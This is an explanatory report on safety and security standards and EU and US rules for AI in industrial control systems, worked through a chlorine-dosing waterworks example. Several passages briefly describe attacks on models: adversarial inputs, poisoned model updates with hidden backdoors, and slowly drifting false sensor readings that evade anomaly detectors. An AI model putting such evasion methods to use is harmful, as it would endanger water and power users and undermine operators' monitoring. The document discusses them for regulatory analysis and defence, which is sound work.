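The waterworks could also lower the target by using a separate controller to limit the dose. The model could then no longer cause a large overdose, though it could still request too little chlorine. If the engineers reduce the harm score from 5 to 4, the risk falls to 8 and the model's zone needs only level 2. The controller needs level 3, because the plant's safety now depends on it, but protecting it is probably easier than protecting a model, its training data and its supplier's cloud. Because a one-point change on an invented scale has moved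 the target by a whole level, the engineers should check whether a slightly different score would change their decision.

### Why a safety integrity level does not measure resistance to attack

Functional safety uses safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4 and are easy to confuse with security levels. A SIL measures how reliably a safety function works when the plant needs it. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) gives the failure-probability bands for functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. For machinery, Pilz's *IEC 62061* gives bands for the probability of failure per hour, up to SIL 3.

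| SIL | Probability of failure when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour (machinery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | – |

These probabilities come from the rates at which hardware fails at random. The 61508 Association, an industry group, gives the example of a system that closes valves when at least two of three sensors report high pressure. It first calculates that the system reduces risk by a factor of 777. The factor drops to 295 for the same equipment when the association allows for more failures with a shared cause and for tests that miss some faults. Both figures are in the SIL 2 band.

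The first calculation assumes that only a tenth of sensor failures have a shared cause, meaning one that affects several sensors at once, yet these failures account for about 93% of the sensors' combined failure probability. An attacker who can falsify all three readings is also a shared cause, but one that cannot be found in records of past hardware failures.

An AI model's failure rate on random inputs does not show how often it will fail under attack. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) analyses a braking system that uses a model to detect signs in images, and defines the model's failure probability as the long-run share of random images that it gets wrong. But an attacker chooses inputs deliberately, so a model that is wrong on 1 in 10,000 ordinary inputs may be wrong on every input the attacker chooses, as with the stickers on the stop sign.

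A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let a be the share of emergencies in which an attacker controls the model's inputs, and assume that the model always fails in those cases. Its overall failure probability is:

P = (1 − a) × 0.0001 + a × 1

With no attacker, the probability P that the safety function fails when needed is 0.0001, which is in the SIL 3 band. If an attacker makes the function fail in 1 of every 100 emergencies, P rises to about 0.0101, which is in the SIL 1 band. To stay within SIL 3, the share of emergencies in which an attacker does this, a, would have to be below about 0.09%. Nobody can measure a in advance, because it depends on what the attacker decides to do, and the attacker may also cause the emergency.

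Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes safety engineering, which prevents a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. Khlaaf also argues that methods designed for random hardware failures don't suit machine learning. Software failures are systematic, meaning they come from the design and will recur until someone changes the design. An attacker can look for such a failure and trigger it repeatedly.

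A SIL is still useful to a security engineer because the safety standards also require careful development, which can remove mistakes an attacker might exploit. But two relays with the same SIL can differ greatly in security if one has no network connection and the other accepts remote commands.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 is the most detailed international guidance on this subject. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report includes an example scheme that classifies AI by its relation to a safety function. The waterworks column is an added illustration.

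| Usage level | Role of the AI | In the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically | Model cuts power to the chlorine pump |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically | Model checks the safety relay's sensor for faults |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system, with automatic decisions possible (B1) or not (B2) | Model helps write or test the shutdown program |
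| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Model sets the dose, and bad doses make the relay act more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Model advises on pump maintenance |

Connecting the maintenance model to the dosing controller moves it from D to C. If the waterworks then removed the relay and relied on the model to prevent overdoses, the model would move to A1.

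The scheme also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. The software libraries under a neural network may be Class I, but the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. For Class II, the scheme allows a model at levels A1 to C to learn only during development. A dosing model that kept adjusting itself to live data would therefore not qualify, even with a relay to catch its mistakes. The waterworks would have to retrain it offline and test each new version.

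Ordinary security standards, including IEC 62443, cover inputs that exploit a software bug, such as by overflowing a program's memory. TR 5469 states that existing standards for non-AI systems "are not sufficient" for inputs that make a model give a wrong answer while the software runs normally. It suggests adversarial training and separate supervision functions, among other measures, but does not cover how to control the cyberattack itself. It also notes that resisting attacks can conflict with safety. A filter that rejects suspicious chlorine readings, for example, might reject the first real sign of an overdose.

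ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification, will succeed the report. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from DIN, Germany's standards body, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use with existing functional safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the series will include general considerations on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, the examples, on 11 April 2026. The series still appears to be in development, so plant operators can't yet cite it as finished.

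This leaves a gap between safety and security standards. BSI shows that the draft of a new edition of IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, refers readers to IEC 62443 for cybersecurity. But TR 5469 finds that standards such as IEC 62443 are not enough against attacks on a model's inputs. An engineer who follows both standards can still have a dosing model that nobody has tested against false readings.

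### How NIS2 rates operators

The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 applies to organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, drinking water and manufacturing. It divides them into essential and important entities, mostly by sector and size. Other EU laws sort digital products into classes and define a high-risk category for AI systems.

A drinking water company with 300 employees is normally an essential entity, and one with 60 employees is an important entity. One with 20 employees and a small turnover is usually outside the directive, with exceptions such as operators that a member state has designated as critical. A large carmaker is normally only an important entity, because the directive puts vehicle manufacturing in its second group of sectors.

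| | Essential entities | Important entities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical members | Large organisations in the first group of sectors, such as energy, transport and water | Medium-sized organisations in those sectors, and medium-sized or large ones in the second group |
| Supervision | Authorities can inspect and audit at any time | Authorities act after evidence of a possible breach |
| Maximum fine must be at least | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €7 million or 1.4%, whichever is higher |

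Both classes have the same basic duties, including risk management, supply-chain security and incident reporting. The measures must be proportionate to the organisation's size, its exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. A 60-person waterworks may therefore need stronger controls on a model that sets the chlorine dose than a much larger company needs on one that predicts pump wear.

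Connecting the model to the dosing controller does not change the company's class. The company's risk assessment should reflect the connection, but the authority supervising an important entity may not look at that assessment until there is evidence of a problem.

### How the grid rules rate control systems

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, which are mandatory security standards for the bulk power system. This system consists mainly of large power plants and high-voltage transmission. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve the standards.

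The standards rate control systems by the facility they serve. Systems at the most important control centres are high impact. Medium-impact systems include shared systems that could disable at least 1,500 megawatts at one power plant, and systems at substations operating at 500 kilovolts or more. Other systems the rules cover are low impact. In March, FERC (2026) approved a new version of the rating standard that revises the definition of "control center" to help companies identify facilities that need more protection.

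Systems with higher ratings must meet more requirements. For example, companies must monitor traffic inside the networks of high-impact systems and of medium-impact systems with certain outside connections. FERC approved this requirement in June 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FERC Finalizes New Internal Network Security Monitoring Requirements for Bulk Electric Systems*.

Certrec's *NERC Terminology Glossary* defines a cyber asset under these rules as a device whose loss or misuse would harm the operation of an important grid facility within 15 minutes. Having a backup doesn't exempt a device, which is sensible because an attacker who can disable the device may be able to disable its backup too.

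The 15-minute test could exclude some important AI. A model that adjusts a large plant's output every few seconds would probably meet it, but one that forecasts tomorrow's demand might not, because its errors take hours to affect the grid. Yet in the simulation by Chen, Tan and Zhang, false day-ahead forecasts led to power cuts on a grid with small reserves. Real operators would have hours to notice a bad forecast, which is a good reason to require less protection for the model but a weaker reason to exempt it entirely.

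### Many low-rated systems at once

Ratings usually cover one facility at a time, but an attacker can target many at once. Suppose 20 solar farms with different owners each produce 100 megawatts and use the same supplier's AI controller. Each farm is far below the 1,500-megawatt threshold, but an attacker who compromised the supplier could shut down all 2,000 megawatts. If one company ran all 20 farms from a single control centre, that centre would probably get a higher rating, but a supplier that only provides updates might have no rating.

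According to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026), most grid control systems are rated low-impact, but a coordinated attack on them could do much more harm than an attack on any one. The order approved new rules for low-impact systems with outside connections. Their owners will have to verify the identity of remote users, protect passwords and other login data in transit, and detect malicious traffic. The older rules required detection only for suppliers' remote access.

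Two commenters wanted the proposal to require more. Tammer Haddad called it a "detection-only approach" and argued that attackers can stay in a network if nobody has to respond to what the owner detects. Michael Ravnitzky asked for response deadlines and for network segmentation, so that an intruder could not use a low-impact system to reach a more important one. FERC declined to add requirements, replying that companies already need incident response plans for low-impact systems and that NERC is working on better guidance.

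FERC's decision is a reasonable first step because checking remote users addresses one of the most common routes into industrial systems. But the critics are right that detection without a deadline may be too slow, since an attacker who had already compromised 20 solar farms could shut them all down within minutes. NERC (2026) found that most of the OT used to generate, transmit and balance electricity now lies outside the medium- and high-impact rules. The security of a large part of the grid therefore depends on the low tier's minimum requirements.

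Regulators could instead rate the supplier or the shared model by the total capacity it can affect. The 20 solar farms would then count as 2,000 megawatts when regulators set requirements for the supplier's update system, while each farm could keep its simpler local controls. Regulators would first need to know which plants use which models.

### When advice becomes control

A rating can also go out of date even if nobody changes the model. At the waterworks, one new connection turned a level 2 maintenance tool into a level 3 control system. An engineer might make that change in an afternoon, and the supplier might not hear about it. If the waterworks reviews its ratings only every three years, the model could set the dose for most of that time while protected only as a maintenance tool.

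The plant can catch this kind of change by requiring a new assessment before any AI component gets permission to write to equipment. Operators may also gradually stop checking the recommended doses, which is harder to notice. The plant could track how often they reject or alter the advice. If that rate falls to zero, the model might be excellent or nobody might be checking, and either way the engineers should rate the model as if it sets the dose.

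### Security levels and attacks on models

The technical requirements in IEC 62443-3-3 date from 2013, and they fit AI poorly in at least three ways. First, a system can meet its target security level even if its model is easy to fool, because a false sensor reading can come from an authenticated device, over a protected connection and within the permitted range. The waterworks could raise every security level in the dosing column to 4, and the model would be no better at recognising a plausible false value.

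Second, confidentiality can matter more than it seems. The waterworks gave confidentiality level 1 because chlorine readings are not secret, and the IEC uses a similar example. But Erba's black-box attacker used normal readings to learn how to hide attacks. Anyone who can copy the historian's data may be able to do the same, so a plant with AI monitoring should consider a higher confidentiality level for its past readings and for the model itself.

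Third, the levels are defined as if an attacker's skill, resources and motivation rise together. The Iranian-affiliated group behind the 2026 attacks had extensive resources but used ordinary engineering software. AI may also give people with general skills some of an industrial specialist's abilities. A plant that chose level 2 because it expected only unskilled attackers should check whether that expectation still holds.

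The levels still help protect the systems around the model. Meeting even level 2 would stop many attacks that rely on exposed controllers and default passwords. For the model itself, the waterworks can add a requirement that IEC 62443 doesn't include, such as a test in which engineers falsify any one sensor's readings and confirm that chlorine stays within safe limits.

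## EU cybersecurity rules for all digital products

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation 2024/2847, puts duties on the makers of digital products. The NIS2 Directive covers operators such as waterworks, but they can't rewrite the software in the controllers they buy. The Act is a horizontal rule, meaning that the same requirements apply to many kinds of product, including baby monitors, office software and industrial controllers. Makers have had to report certain security problems since 11 September 2026, and most of their other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

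### Why one law covers so many products

The EU already had cybersecurity rules for some sectors, such as medical devices and cars. Rather than add separate rules for industrial equipment, toys and other products, legislators wrote a horizontal law, which covers digital products in general. One reason they gave is that an attacker can enter a network through an unimportant product and move on to an important one. In the US water attacks of July 2026, attackers most often got in through a PLC connected directly to a cellular modem. A rule covering only industrial controllers such as PLCs would not have applied to the modem.

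Products in different sectors also share software. If a controller and a hospital lift contain the same communications library, a flaw in it exposes both, and sector rules protect both only if they also cover lifts. Legislators also wanted to keep companies that sell across the EU from facing overlapping national and European requirements.

The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)454* (2022), which accompanied the original proposal, said that many existing products had known weaknesses and got security updates late or never, and that buyers had too little information to choose safer ones. It cited an estimate that cybercrime cost the world €5.5 trillion a year by 2021, but that figure includes attacks that safer products would not prevent.

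The drawback of one law for all digital products is that its wording has to suit every product. The Act's first requirement is an "appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks", so the maker of a chlorine controller has to work out what level is appropriate for the risks of chlorine.

### Essential requirements, standards and the CE marking

EU product laws typically set essential requirements, which describe the result a product must achieve and leave the method open. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a product to protect its commands and programs from changes the user has not authorised, but it does not prescribe a particular kind of digital signature.

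Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and companies can choose whether to use them. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company that uses another method has to explain in its technical documentation how that method meets the requirements.

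Before selling a product, the maker carries out a conformity assessment to check that the product meets the requirements. Under internal control, the maker does this itself. Otherwise, a notified body (an independent organisation that a national authority has approved) examines either the product's design or the maker's whole quality system. The maker then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the product.

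A member state can't add its own cybersecurity requirements for selling a compliant product, but it can require operators covered by NIS2 to use products that meet stricter requirements. National authorities can inspect products already on sale and order a maker to fix, withdraw or recall them. Fines for breaking the main rules can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

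### What falls inside the Act

The Act covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect, even indirectly, to another device or a network. It exempts most medical devices, cars, certified aviation products, marine equipment and products made only for defence or national security. It also exempts spare parts that replace identical ones, so a plant can still repair an old controller with the original type of circuit board.

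The Act probably doesn't cover a model that the waterworks trains for its own use, because nobody supplies the model on the market. Few EU manufacturers develop their own AI, so this exception would apply to few of them. The Act can still cover software libraries that the waterworks buys to build the model.

### One controller from design to end of support

Suppose a company plans to start selling a chlorine-dosing controller with a built-in AI model in March 2028. It starts with a cybersecurity risk assessment, which has to consider the controller's purpose, its foreseeable uses, where it will operate and how long plants are expected to use it. If the company advertises the controller to waterworks, the assessment has to account for the harm a cyberattack could do to people who drink the water.

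The assessment determines how each essential requirement applies. The right-hand column gives possible measures, which the Act does not prescribe.

| Requirement | In the chlorine controller |
|---|---|
| Secure default settings | No shared default password; remote access switched off |
| Control of access | Separate permissions for reading the dose and changing it |
| Integrity of data, commands and programs | The controller rejects a model file without a valid signature |
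| Availability of essential functions | A fixed dose takes over if the model stops |
| Small attack surface | No unused network services |
| Limited impact from an incident | A separate processor enforces the dose limits |
| Records of relevant activity | Logs of model changes and unusual requests |

The requirement in the first row would have been enough to stop some of the July attackers. But a manufacturer and a business customer can agree on different default settings for a tailor-made product, so a plant that orders custom equipment should check its contract.

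The company must also sell the controller without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could use effectively in practice. Read literally, this could include a model that the company knows an attacker can fool with slowly drifting sensor readings. Nearly any model that relies on sensor data has some weakness of this kind, so a strict reading could keep most of them off the market.

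A more workable reading would let the company reduce the risk outside the model, for example with dose limits or an independent sensor. The preamble partly supports this. If a requirement doesn't suit a product, the maker can address the remaining risk by other means, such as warning users or limiting the product to trusted environments. A company could abuse that option by declaring that its controller is only for trusted networks, leaving the waterworks to deal with the risk.

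#### Other companies' components

If the controller contains a pre-trained model from another company, the maker must take reasonable care that the model does not weaken the product's security. The preamble suggests looking for a CE marking, reviewing the history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases and running extra tests. These steps work better for ordinary software than for a poisoned model, because a backdoor can stay hidden until its trigger appears.

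The maker must also draw up a machine-readable software bill of materials (SBOM). It must cover at least the top-level dependencies, the components the product uses directly, so a pre-trained model inside one of those components might not appear. The maker doesn't have to publish the SBOM, so the waterworks should ask for it, and where the model came from, before buying.

#### Sale and support

The Act doesn't require an outside check for industrial controllers, so the company can do the conformity assessment itself. It compiles the technical documentation, including the risk assessment and test reports, signs the declaration and applies the CE marking. Each unit must meet the requirements when it goes on the market, so the company can't keep selling a 2026 design unchanged in 2028 if the design doesn't meet them.

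The company then has to handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must reflect how long customers are likely to use the product. The period must last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. The preamble mentions industrial control systems as products that often last much longer than five years. If plants normally keep such controllers for 15 years, support for the first units should last until about March 2043.

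During that time, the company must test the controller's security regularly, fix flaws without delay and normally provide free security updates. If it finds a flaw in someone else's component, it must tell whoever maintains that component. Each update must remain available for ten years after its release or until support ends, whichever is later.

When deciding how long to support a controller, the manufacturer may consider how long suppliers will support its core components. This could cause disputes over AI products, because the supplier of a model or AI chip may support it for only a few years, while the controller should last 15. Buyers can at least see the problem in advance, because the manufacturer must state the month and year when support ends.

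### Updates that change the model

For many consumer products, security updates have to install automatically by default. The Act makes an exception for industrial environments where an automatic update could interfere with operations. The controller's maker still has to provide updates promptly and tell customers about them, but the waterworks can test an update before installing it.

Makers should also separate security updates from new features where technically feasible. This is easy if the flaw is in a communications library. But if the maker retrains the model to resist false readings, the same update may change how the controller doses chlorine in normal operation, so the waterworks would have to test the update as a new version.

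Some updates are large enough to require a new check of the product's compliance and possibly a new conformity assessment. The Act calls a change a substantial modification if it affects compliance with the product's security requirements or changes the purpose for which the maker assessed it. Under this test:

- A patch that only fixes a security flaw is normally not a substantial modification.
- Retraining on recent data is probably not one if the original risk assessment allowed for it and the risk doesn't increase.
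- Adding a language-model assistant that reads maintenance tickets probably is one, because it gives attackers a new way to send input to the product.
- An update that lets a maintenance model set the chlorine dose almost certainly is one, because the model has a new purpose.

The result in the last case changes if the waterworks makes the connection itself. Someone who substantially modifies a product takes on the maker's duties only if they also supply the modified product on the market. The waterworks is only changing its own equipment, so the Act would probably not require a new assessment. The waterworks would have to catch the change through its own risk management under NIS2.

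### AI that runs somewhere else

The controller's model might run on a server in another country instead of inside the controller. The Act treats such a service as part of the product if the product can't perform one of its functions without it and the maker either developed it or was responsible for its development. If the maker's cloud model calculates the chlorine dose, for example, the maker has to secure both the controller and the model.

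The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the Commission's final guidance, software that runs remotely and that users merely access is not a product under the Act. So if the waterworks separately subscribes to another company's forecasting website, it gets no CE marking, support period or SBOM for the forecasting model, even if its operators rely on it every day. NIS2 may apply to the company that provides the service.

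The Act is harder to apply when a controller sends questions to another company's general-purpose language model. If that company developed the model independently, the service is probably outside the Act, but the controller's maker must still cover wrong or malicious answers in its risk assessment. The Open Regulatory Compliance Working Group's *CRA FAQ*, a guide from an open-source industry group, describes the rules on remote processing as substantially broadening the Act's scope and lists topics that need more clarification from the Commission.

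### Reporting since September 2026

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. An incident is severe if it threatens the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it could put malicious code into the product or its user's network. If an attacker replaced a supplier's model update with a poisoned version, that would probably be a severe incident, even if no customer had installed the update yet.

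| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of it | Within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

The reports go through one website to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA, *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*, 2026). The maker must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves.

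These reporting duties apply to products already on the market, including controllers that plants installed years ago. The Act's other requirements apply to products sold before 11 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A maker may therefore have to report an attack on an old controller without any duty under the Act to fix the flaw. A controller sold in November 2027 and used for 15 years could remain in this position until 2042.

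The website opened on time, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026). A week before the launch, ComplexDiscovery reported that companies would at first have to complete each report by hand and could not submit voluntary reports. It also noted that the Act's article on fines does not take effect early, which would mean that a company that fails to report faces no fine under the Act until December 2027.

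The new reporting duties could produce the first official record of an attack on industrial AI, but only if the manufacturer learns of the attack. If a waterworks blames a missed overflow on a faulty sensor, for example, it won't know to tell the manufacturer about an attack. ENISA must complete its first report on trends in these notifications by September 2028.

### Default, important and critical products

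The Act sorts products into classes, which affect who checks a product. The essential requirements are the same for all of them.

| Class | Examples | Conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Default | PLCs and SCADA systems | The maker can do it |
| Important, class I | Operating systems, password managers, routers, smart door locks, baby monitors | The maker can do it if it fully applies suitable harmonised standards, Commission specifications or an EU certification scheme; otherwise a notified body |
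| Important, class II | Firewalls, intrusion detection and prevention systems | A notified body or a suitable EU certificate |
| Critical | Smart meter gateways, smartcards | An EU certificate if the Commission requires one; otherwise as for class II |

The class depends on a product's core function. A controller with a built-in firewall remains in the default class, although the same firewall sold separately belongs to class II. An anomaly detector sold to find intruders is probably an intrusion detection system and needs an outside check, while the same model sold to find worn pumps is probably a default product. The supplier can't avoid the check just by changing the manual, because a product's intended purpose also depends on its advertising.

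The original proposal ranked industrial controllers much higher than the final law does. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2022) put PLCs, SCADA systems and similar equipment in class I, or in class II if the maker intended them for essential entities such as large water companies. Robot controllers and industrial firewalls were also in class II. The European Commission's *Proposal 15.9.2022, Cyber Resilience Act* (2022) listed intended use in industrial settings among the criteria for judging a product's risk, and a 2023 draft from the Council of the European Union still included industrial control settings. The final law has no such criterion, and its lists include neither PLCs nor SCADA systems.

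As a result, a company can approve its own controller for a city's water supply, while the maker of a baby monitor may need an outside check. The final criteria cover products that could endanger their users' health or safety, but the people who drink the water are not the controller's users.

Classifying products by function has good arguments in its favor. A PLC's maker often doesn't know whether a customer will install it in a brewery or a waterworks. Sending every PLC to a notified body could also delay sales and use up inspectors' time on controllers that can do little harm. Operators of critical plants know where the equipment will be used, and they can still demand an outside certificate when they buy it.

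These arguments are weaker when the maker advertises a controller for drinking water or designs it for a safety function, because the maker then knows the dangers. A small waterworks also has little power to demand a certificate from a large supplier. The Commission can add products to the important classes without a new law, normally with at least 12 months' notice. Adding controllers intended for essential entities would restore part of the 2022 proposal without covering every PLC. An outside check would improve passwords, access control and updates more than the AI model, since inspectors have no agreed test for the model's resistance to false readings.

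### Objections and replies

The German industry federation BDI opposed the broader lists. In its December 2022 position paper, *Cyber Resilience Act*, it accepted risk-based classes but considered the proposed ones too broad, citing industrial control systems among its examples. The shorter final lists largely meet this objection, though the federation may not have caused the change.

Companies also complain that they can't tell what the law requires. The Commission adopted guidance on 27 July 2026, but it is not legally binding, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes. Roith's *CRA* (2026) uses two recent statements from the German machine builders' association VDMA to argue that manufacturers still have to settle some questions themselves, record their reasons and review them later. Roith's company sells advice on complying with the Act, so it benefits from the uncertainty, but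 the unclear cases involving AI support the argument.

Open-source developers feared that the Act would impose a manufacturer's duties on volunteers who publish free code. This matters for industrial AI because much of it relies on free machine-learning libraries. The final text excludes people who merely contribute code to someone else's project and free software that its makers don't monetise. Foundations that support such software for commercial use have lighter duties, including a security policy and some reporting, and authorities can't fine them under the Act. A company that builds a free library into its controller is responsible for the controller's security. These rules protect volunteers well, but a project that earns money from its software may still find it hard to tell which rules apply.

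Security researchers objected to the reporting rules because a maker may have to report a flaw before a fix exists, which gives the authorities details that an attacker or an intelligence service could use. The Act limits the danger by requiring reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In exceptional cases, the national team can delay sharing a report with other countries, and ENISA may at first receive only general information. These limits mean that fewer people know about a flaw, but it could still leak or be misused by a government. The Commission has to review the reporting system by September 2028.

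Flaws that researchers find through good-faith testing do not trigger the mandatory reports. Makers must publish a way for researchers to submit such findings. However, the Act only encourages member states to protect researchers from prosecution, so someone who tests a controller may still face legal risks in some countries.

### The state of the standards

The first European standard written to support the Act has been published, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Complying with the standard gives no presumption of conformity with the Act until the standard is cited in the Official Journal. If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications under certain conditions.

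Late standards cause the most trouble for makers of class I products, who must then use a notified body unless another accepted specification or certificate is available. The chlorine controller's maker can assess its own product with or without the standards. It could design the controller to IEC 62443 and explain in the technical documentation how this meets the Act's requirements, but it would get no presumption of conformity unless the Official Journal cited a harmonised version. The company would also need its own evidence for the model, such as tests with falsified sensor readings.

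## EU rules for high-risk AI and machinery

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to a chlorine controller whether or not it contains AI. The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) adds requirements for the AI itself, including protection against poisoned training data and deceptive inputs, but only if the system is high-risk. In July 2026, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744) changed the definition of which industrial systems are high-risk, postponed the requirements and moved machinery into a separate regime.

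### What makes industrial AI high-risk

Industrial AI can be high-risk as part of a regulated product or as part of critical infrastructure.

The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, regulated by certain EU safety laws, such as those on lifts, pressure equipment and gas appliances. It applies only if the safety law requires an outside body to assess the product. A check that concerns only radio interference, for example, doesn't count.

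The EU's high-risk category for critical infrastructure covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Under the amended definition, AI is a safety component if either of these is true:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property.

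AI used solely for convenience, automation, performance optimisation or similar purposes unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This exception doesn't mention property, although the definition does. If a model saves energy at a pumping station, and its failure could wreck an expensive pump but hurt nobody, the supplier could argue that the model is only an optimisation tool.

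The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply the definition. They came out on 19 May, before the July amendment, and the consultation closed on 23 July, according to Arendt's *AI Act*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have published one by early December. The final guidelines won't be binding either, but national authorities will probably use them as a starting point.

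The European Commission's example for products is AI that makes a household gas boiler burn more efficiently. This AI is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or an explosion, even though saving fuel is not a safety function. AI that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because its failure would lead only to discomfort or a higher bill.

The draft is stricter about infrastructure, where AI is high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and its user is an organisation that a member state has designated as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. The same chlorine model could therefore be high-risk in a city's waterworks but not in a small town's, even though it could poison people in both places.

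A supplier may not know which of its customers are designated as critical operators, because designations can be confidential. The European Commission says a critical operator can require compliance in its contract without disclosing its status.

### A maintenance predictor

The Commission's draft gives conflicting guidance on predictive maintenance. It lists detecting worn parts as a safety function if skipping the maintenance could directly lead to physical harm. But in its examples, it excludes tools that predict maintenance needs for roads and gas pipelines, because other safety measures keep working without them.

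These positions are compatible if classification depends on what else protects against the fault. A model that predicts wear on a pump with a spare would not be high-risk, but one that provides the only warning of a crack in a designated company's gas main probably would be.

Many maintenance tools only advise people, but they may still count as high-risk. Under the draft, a supplier can't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. However, the draft excludes a tool that warns grid operators of coming outages, partly because the tool only informs them. The European Commission reasons that a false warning would not cause an outage. It doesn't discuss a missed warning, which is what an attacker would want, although it counts missed detections as failures in the chapter on products.

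### A gas-pressure controller

The draft gives no example of a pressure controller in a gas network. A model that a gas company uses to set the pressure in a town's pipes has a safety function if its purpose is to close a valve when the pressure becomes dangerous. Such a model is high-risk if the company is designated.

A model that only adjusts pressure to save energy is harder to classify. It appears to qualify as high-risk because its failure could raise the pressure enough to cause leaks and explosions. But the AI Act's preamble describes safety components of infrastructure as parts that the system doesn't need to function, and the European Commission similarly compares a bridge-monitoring AI to an emergency button. A strict reading would make a protective add-on high-risk but exclude a controller that could cause an explosion.

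The July amendment weakens the strict reading. The classification article now states that AI qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a preamble cannot override an article. The energy-saving controller is therefore probably high-risk unless something else would prevent the harm.

The draft tells suppliers to consider whether a backup protects the infrastructure, which gives companies a good reason to install one, such as a mechanical relief valve. However, the draft does not distinguish accidents from attacks. A software limit on the same controller might be an adequate backup against a faulty model but useless against an intruder who can change both the model and the limit. An authority should count a company's backup only if an attacker cannot disable it through the AI or its controller.

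Similar AI may also be high-risk as part of a product. The European Commission lists AI that predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown as a safety component of pressure equipment. EU law requires an outside body to check this equipment, except for the less hazardous types.

### A cyber-intrusion detector

Recital 55 of the AI Act excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. The European Commission applies this exclusion to an AI system that monitors a grid's communication network for intruders, so the system is not high-risk even at a designated company.

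The Commission reads the exclusion as limited to critical infrastructure, so a cybersecurity component of a product such as a lift or a pressure vessel can be a safety component if its failure could endanger someone. The table summarises how the three systems would probably be classified. A system in the product column is high-risk only if the product itself also needs an outside assessment.

| System | In a regulated product | In designated critical infrastructure |
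|---|---|---|
| Maintenance predictor | High-risk if missed wear could endanger people or property | Usually not, if independent safety systems remain |
| Gas-pressure controller | High-risk if it prevents dangerous pressure or could cause it | Probably high-risk, unless an independent backup would prevent the harm |
| Intrusion detector | High-risk if its failure could endanger people or property | Not high-risk if used solely for cybersecurity |

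The exclusion matters most for anomaly detectors like those researchers have attacked in the Singapore testbeds, because an intruder, a stuck valve or a worn pump could set off the alarm.

Suppose two companies sell the same model to a designated waterworks, one advertising it only as a way to find intruders and the other as an alarm for overflowing tanks. The intruder detector would not be classed as high-risk, but the overflow alarm probably would. Both would fail in the same way if an attacker lowered the reported water level slowly enough.

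In the Commission's examples for electricity, a detector of unusual data patterns is high-risk if it supports decisions on critical functions such as grid stability or shutdown. It is not high-risk if a human operator then checks the patterns it finds, because it only enriches the operator's decisions. Most such detectors in a control room would fit both descriptions.

One reasonable argument for excluding pure security tools is that their makers have to update them often, and a heavy approval process could slow those updates. Another is that the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside check for intrusion detection systems. But that check was not designed around false sensor readings, so the law doesn't expressly require an excluded detector to resist the attacks researchers have used against such detectors.

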